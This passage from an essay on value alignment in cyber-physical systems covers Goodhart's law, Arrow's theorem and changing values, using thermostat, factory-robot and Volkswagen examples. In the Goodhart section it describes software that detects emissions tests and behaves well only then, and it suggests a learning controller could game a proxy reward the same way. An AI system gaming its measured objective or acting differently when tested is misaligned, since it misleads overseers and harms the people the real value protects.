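None of these use cases involves a machine that moves or heats anything. A cyber-physical system would also need sensors to measure each property, and it would act on their readings even when those were wrong.

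### When the measurement becomes the target

Every property that designers can check is a proxy for the value they care about. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza discuss simulations of city water policy that use average water use per person as a measure of sustainability. The measure is sensible, but a city could meet its target while residents drilled unmetered private wells. Noriega and Plaza list how to validate such an interpretation among their open research questions.

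A proxy usually follows its value fairly well at first, or nobody would have chosen it. Optimisation weakens the connection because the software searches for the easiest way to get a good measurement, which may do little for the value. The tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose the thermometer in a flat hangs near the radiator. With steady heating, it reads 19 °C, the chair by the window is at 18 °C, and the fuel costs €10 a day. With short bursts of heat, the thermometer reads 18 °C, the chair is at 15 °C, and the fuel costs €7. A caretaker who set the valves by hand would probably never try the bursts. A controller that minimises fuel use while keeping the reading at 18 °C will use them, because heating the thermometer is cheaper than heating the room.

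Regulators used emissions in a standard laboratory test as a proxy for how much cars would pollute the air. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and fully applied the emission controls only during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

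The Volkswagen case shows how far a proxy can diverge from the value it stands for in a machine that passes its official test. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, so the case doesn't show that software develops such behaviour by itself. But a learning controller with the same sensors could arrive at a similar policy without anyone intending it if its reward depended only on test results. Badly designed driving rewards fail for the same reason.

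Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring the cars' exhaust as they drove on ordinary roads. Designers can likewise test a system with a measurement that its controller doesn't optimise. In the apartment block, an inspector could put a portable thermometer by the chair on a few random days and ask the tenant whether the room is comfortable. If the designers later add that thermometer to the controller's objective, they will need a new independent check.

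### Three groups and no majority winner

Even good measurements don't determine whose values should prevail. In a hypothetical factory, three groups have to choose whether the mobile robots will move slowly, move fast, or track every worker's position and slow down only when someone is near.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Slow | Fast | Tracked |
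| Managers | Fast | Tracked | Slow |
| Safety officers | Tracked | Slow | Fast |

Each group has one vote. Workers and safety officers prefer slow to fast, so slow wins that comparison by two votes to one. Workers and managers prefer fast to tracked, and managers and safety officers prefer tracked to slow. Each option therefore loses to one of the others.

If the factory votes in two rounds, whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result they like. If slow faces fast first, slow wins and then loses to tracked. If fast faces tracked first, the final winner is slow, and if tracked faces slow first, it is fast.

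An engineer can't encode the majority's preferences in a controller if the majority prefers slow to fast, fast to tracked, and tracked to slow. A weighted objective gives each option a number, and no three numbers can produce that cycle. A rulebook also needs consistent priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* similarly represents how well options serve a value as a ranking that allows ties but not cycles.

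The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns any method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
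- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Groups can sometimes agree, but the theorem means that no method is guaranteed to work for every possible set of rankings, so designers have to give something up.

They could limit the question to the factory's top speed. If everyone liked speeds less the further they were from their own favourite, the middle favourite would beat every other speed in a majority vote. When options lie along a line in this way, nobody ranks the middle one last. The method doesn't work for the three options above because each is some group's last choice.

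They could award points, such as two for a first choice and one for a second, but this method violates the second condition. In the factory, each option gets three points, so the result is a tie.

They could also ask how strongly people feel. Someone then has to compare a worker's dislike of tracking with a manager's dislike of delay, and both have a reason to exaggerate. Even with honest numbers, Sierra and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a new setting improves one worker's safety by 0.8 and reduces their privacy by 0.4. For a second worker, it reduces safety by 0.4 and improves privacy by 0.8. If the software takes the worse number for each worker and then averages across workers, the result is −0.4, which counts against the setting. If it averages each value across workers and then takes the worse average, the result is 0.2, which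 counts in favour. Averaging at both steps avoids this problem but can hide a large loss to one person.

Designers can also leave the ranking incomplete. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that learns how clinicians understand the four medical principles from cases that people have scored. The software discards a treatment if another does at least as well on every principle and better on at least one, then leaves the final choice to the user. The researchers have not yet reported how this affects the hospital's protocols. The approach suits decisions made with a doctor present. In the factory, this kind of filter would discard nothing, because each option is one group's favourite, and someone would still have to set the robots' speed.

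The law can also give one group the final say on some matters, such as by letting safety officers veto a dangerous speed. Or the factory can look for a better option, such as using anonymous scanners to slow the robots. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out adding an option that everyone prefers.

The design process in Noriega and Plaza's *Four Settings and a Proposal* assumes that stakeholders can reach consensus on decisions about values. That is plausible for labels such as "safety" and "efficiency", which few people would oppose, but less so for how fast a robot should move. Tzeng and Dignum are right to treat combining values as a question of fairness as well as an optimisation problem.

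### Values that change during a machine's life

Even if the three groups agree on what they want now, that may change while a production line or heating system is in use, which may be for decades. Osman and d'Inverno summarise five ways in which values change, as distinguished by Van de Poel. The table gives invented examples of these for the apartment block.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
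| A new value emerges | Tenants start to care about the boiler's carbon emissions |
| A value becomes relevant | The landlord adds occupancy sensors, so privacy now matters |
| A value becomes more or less important | Fuel prices double, and cost matters more than before |
| People understand a value differently | Fairness comes to mean equal comfort instead of equal temperatures |
| People specify a value differently | New health advice raises the minimum from 18 °C to 19 °C |

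Osman and d'Inverno can represent all five by adding items to their diagrams or changing the importance numbers, but changing the building is harder. If tenants decide that comfort depends on the temperature where they sit, the controller can't apply this definition until someone installs thermometers there.

To deal with changing values, Van de Poel proposes making technology adaptable, flexible or robust. An adaptable system is one people can modify later, such as a boiler room with space for a heat pump and a controller with replaceable software. People can use a flexible system in new ways without modifying it, for example by setting a different target for each room. A robust system still serves people well when their values change. Good insulation, for example, keeps flats warm and cuts bills and emissions, so it remains useful whichever of these matters most to people.

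These remedies have drawbacks. A system that is easy to improve is also easy to make worse. Tesla introduced its rolling stop through one software update and removed it through another. Each update also requires repeating at least some of the verification. Designers who want flexibility may install extra sensors for possible later use, which puts privacy at risk from the first day. Robustness is the safest choice where it is available, because it works even if nobody notices that values have changed. But it doesn't settle every question of values, such as which flat in an insulated building gets the last of the heat on the coldest night.

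### Should designers encode values at all?

Given these difficulties, one might conclude that designers should leave values to negotiation at work rather than encode them. On this view, workers and managers should settle a robot's speed as they settle pay or working hours. Putting a number in the controller makes a temporary compromise look like a technical fact and gives power to whoever maintains the software. People who negotiate can respond to unforeseen cases, give their reasons and change their minds.

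*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also moves the focus away from encoding, though it doesn't argue for leaving values to negotiation. It holds that studying the conditions in which misalignment arises is more productive than looking for the correct values and ways to encode them. It starts from principal-agent economics, which studies people who rely on others to act for them. In the factory, this would mean examining whom the robots' designers work for before examining the objective they wrote.

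The main reply to the negotiation view is that every controller encodes some values. The robots have to move at some speed. If the negotiators don't choose it, a programmer will, or the robots will run at the supplier's default, and that speed is still a trade-off between output and safety. The heating controller likewise had to use either the average shortfall or the largest one. Some protections also have to act faster than people can negotiate, such as stopping a robot arm that is about to hit someone's hand.

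This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that designers should make the decisions. Workers and managers could negotiate the top speed, how long the factory keeps location data, and who may change either setting. They could also give each setting an expiry date, after which both sides have to renew or replace it. To do this, they need to know which settings exist, and that is much easier with a written speed limit than with an objective that software has learned from examples.

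Negotiation also has a weakness that Van de Poel sees in compromises generally, which is that the more powerful side may get its way. Some of the people at risk never take part. For example, a works agreement between Uber and its test drivers would not have included the woman crossing the road in Tempe, so her protection had to come from the law or from someone with the authority to speak for pedestrians.
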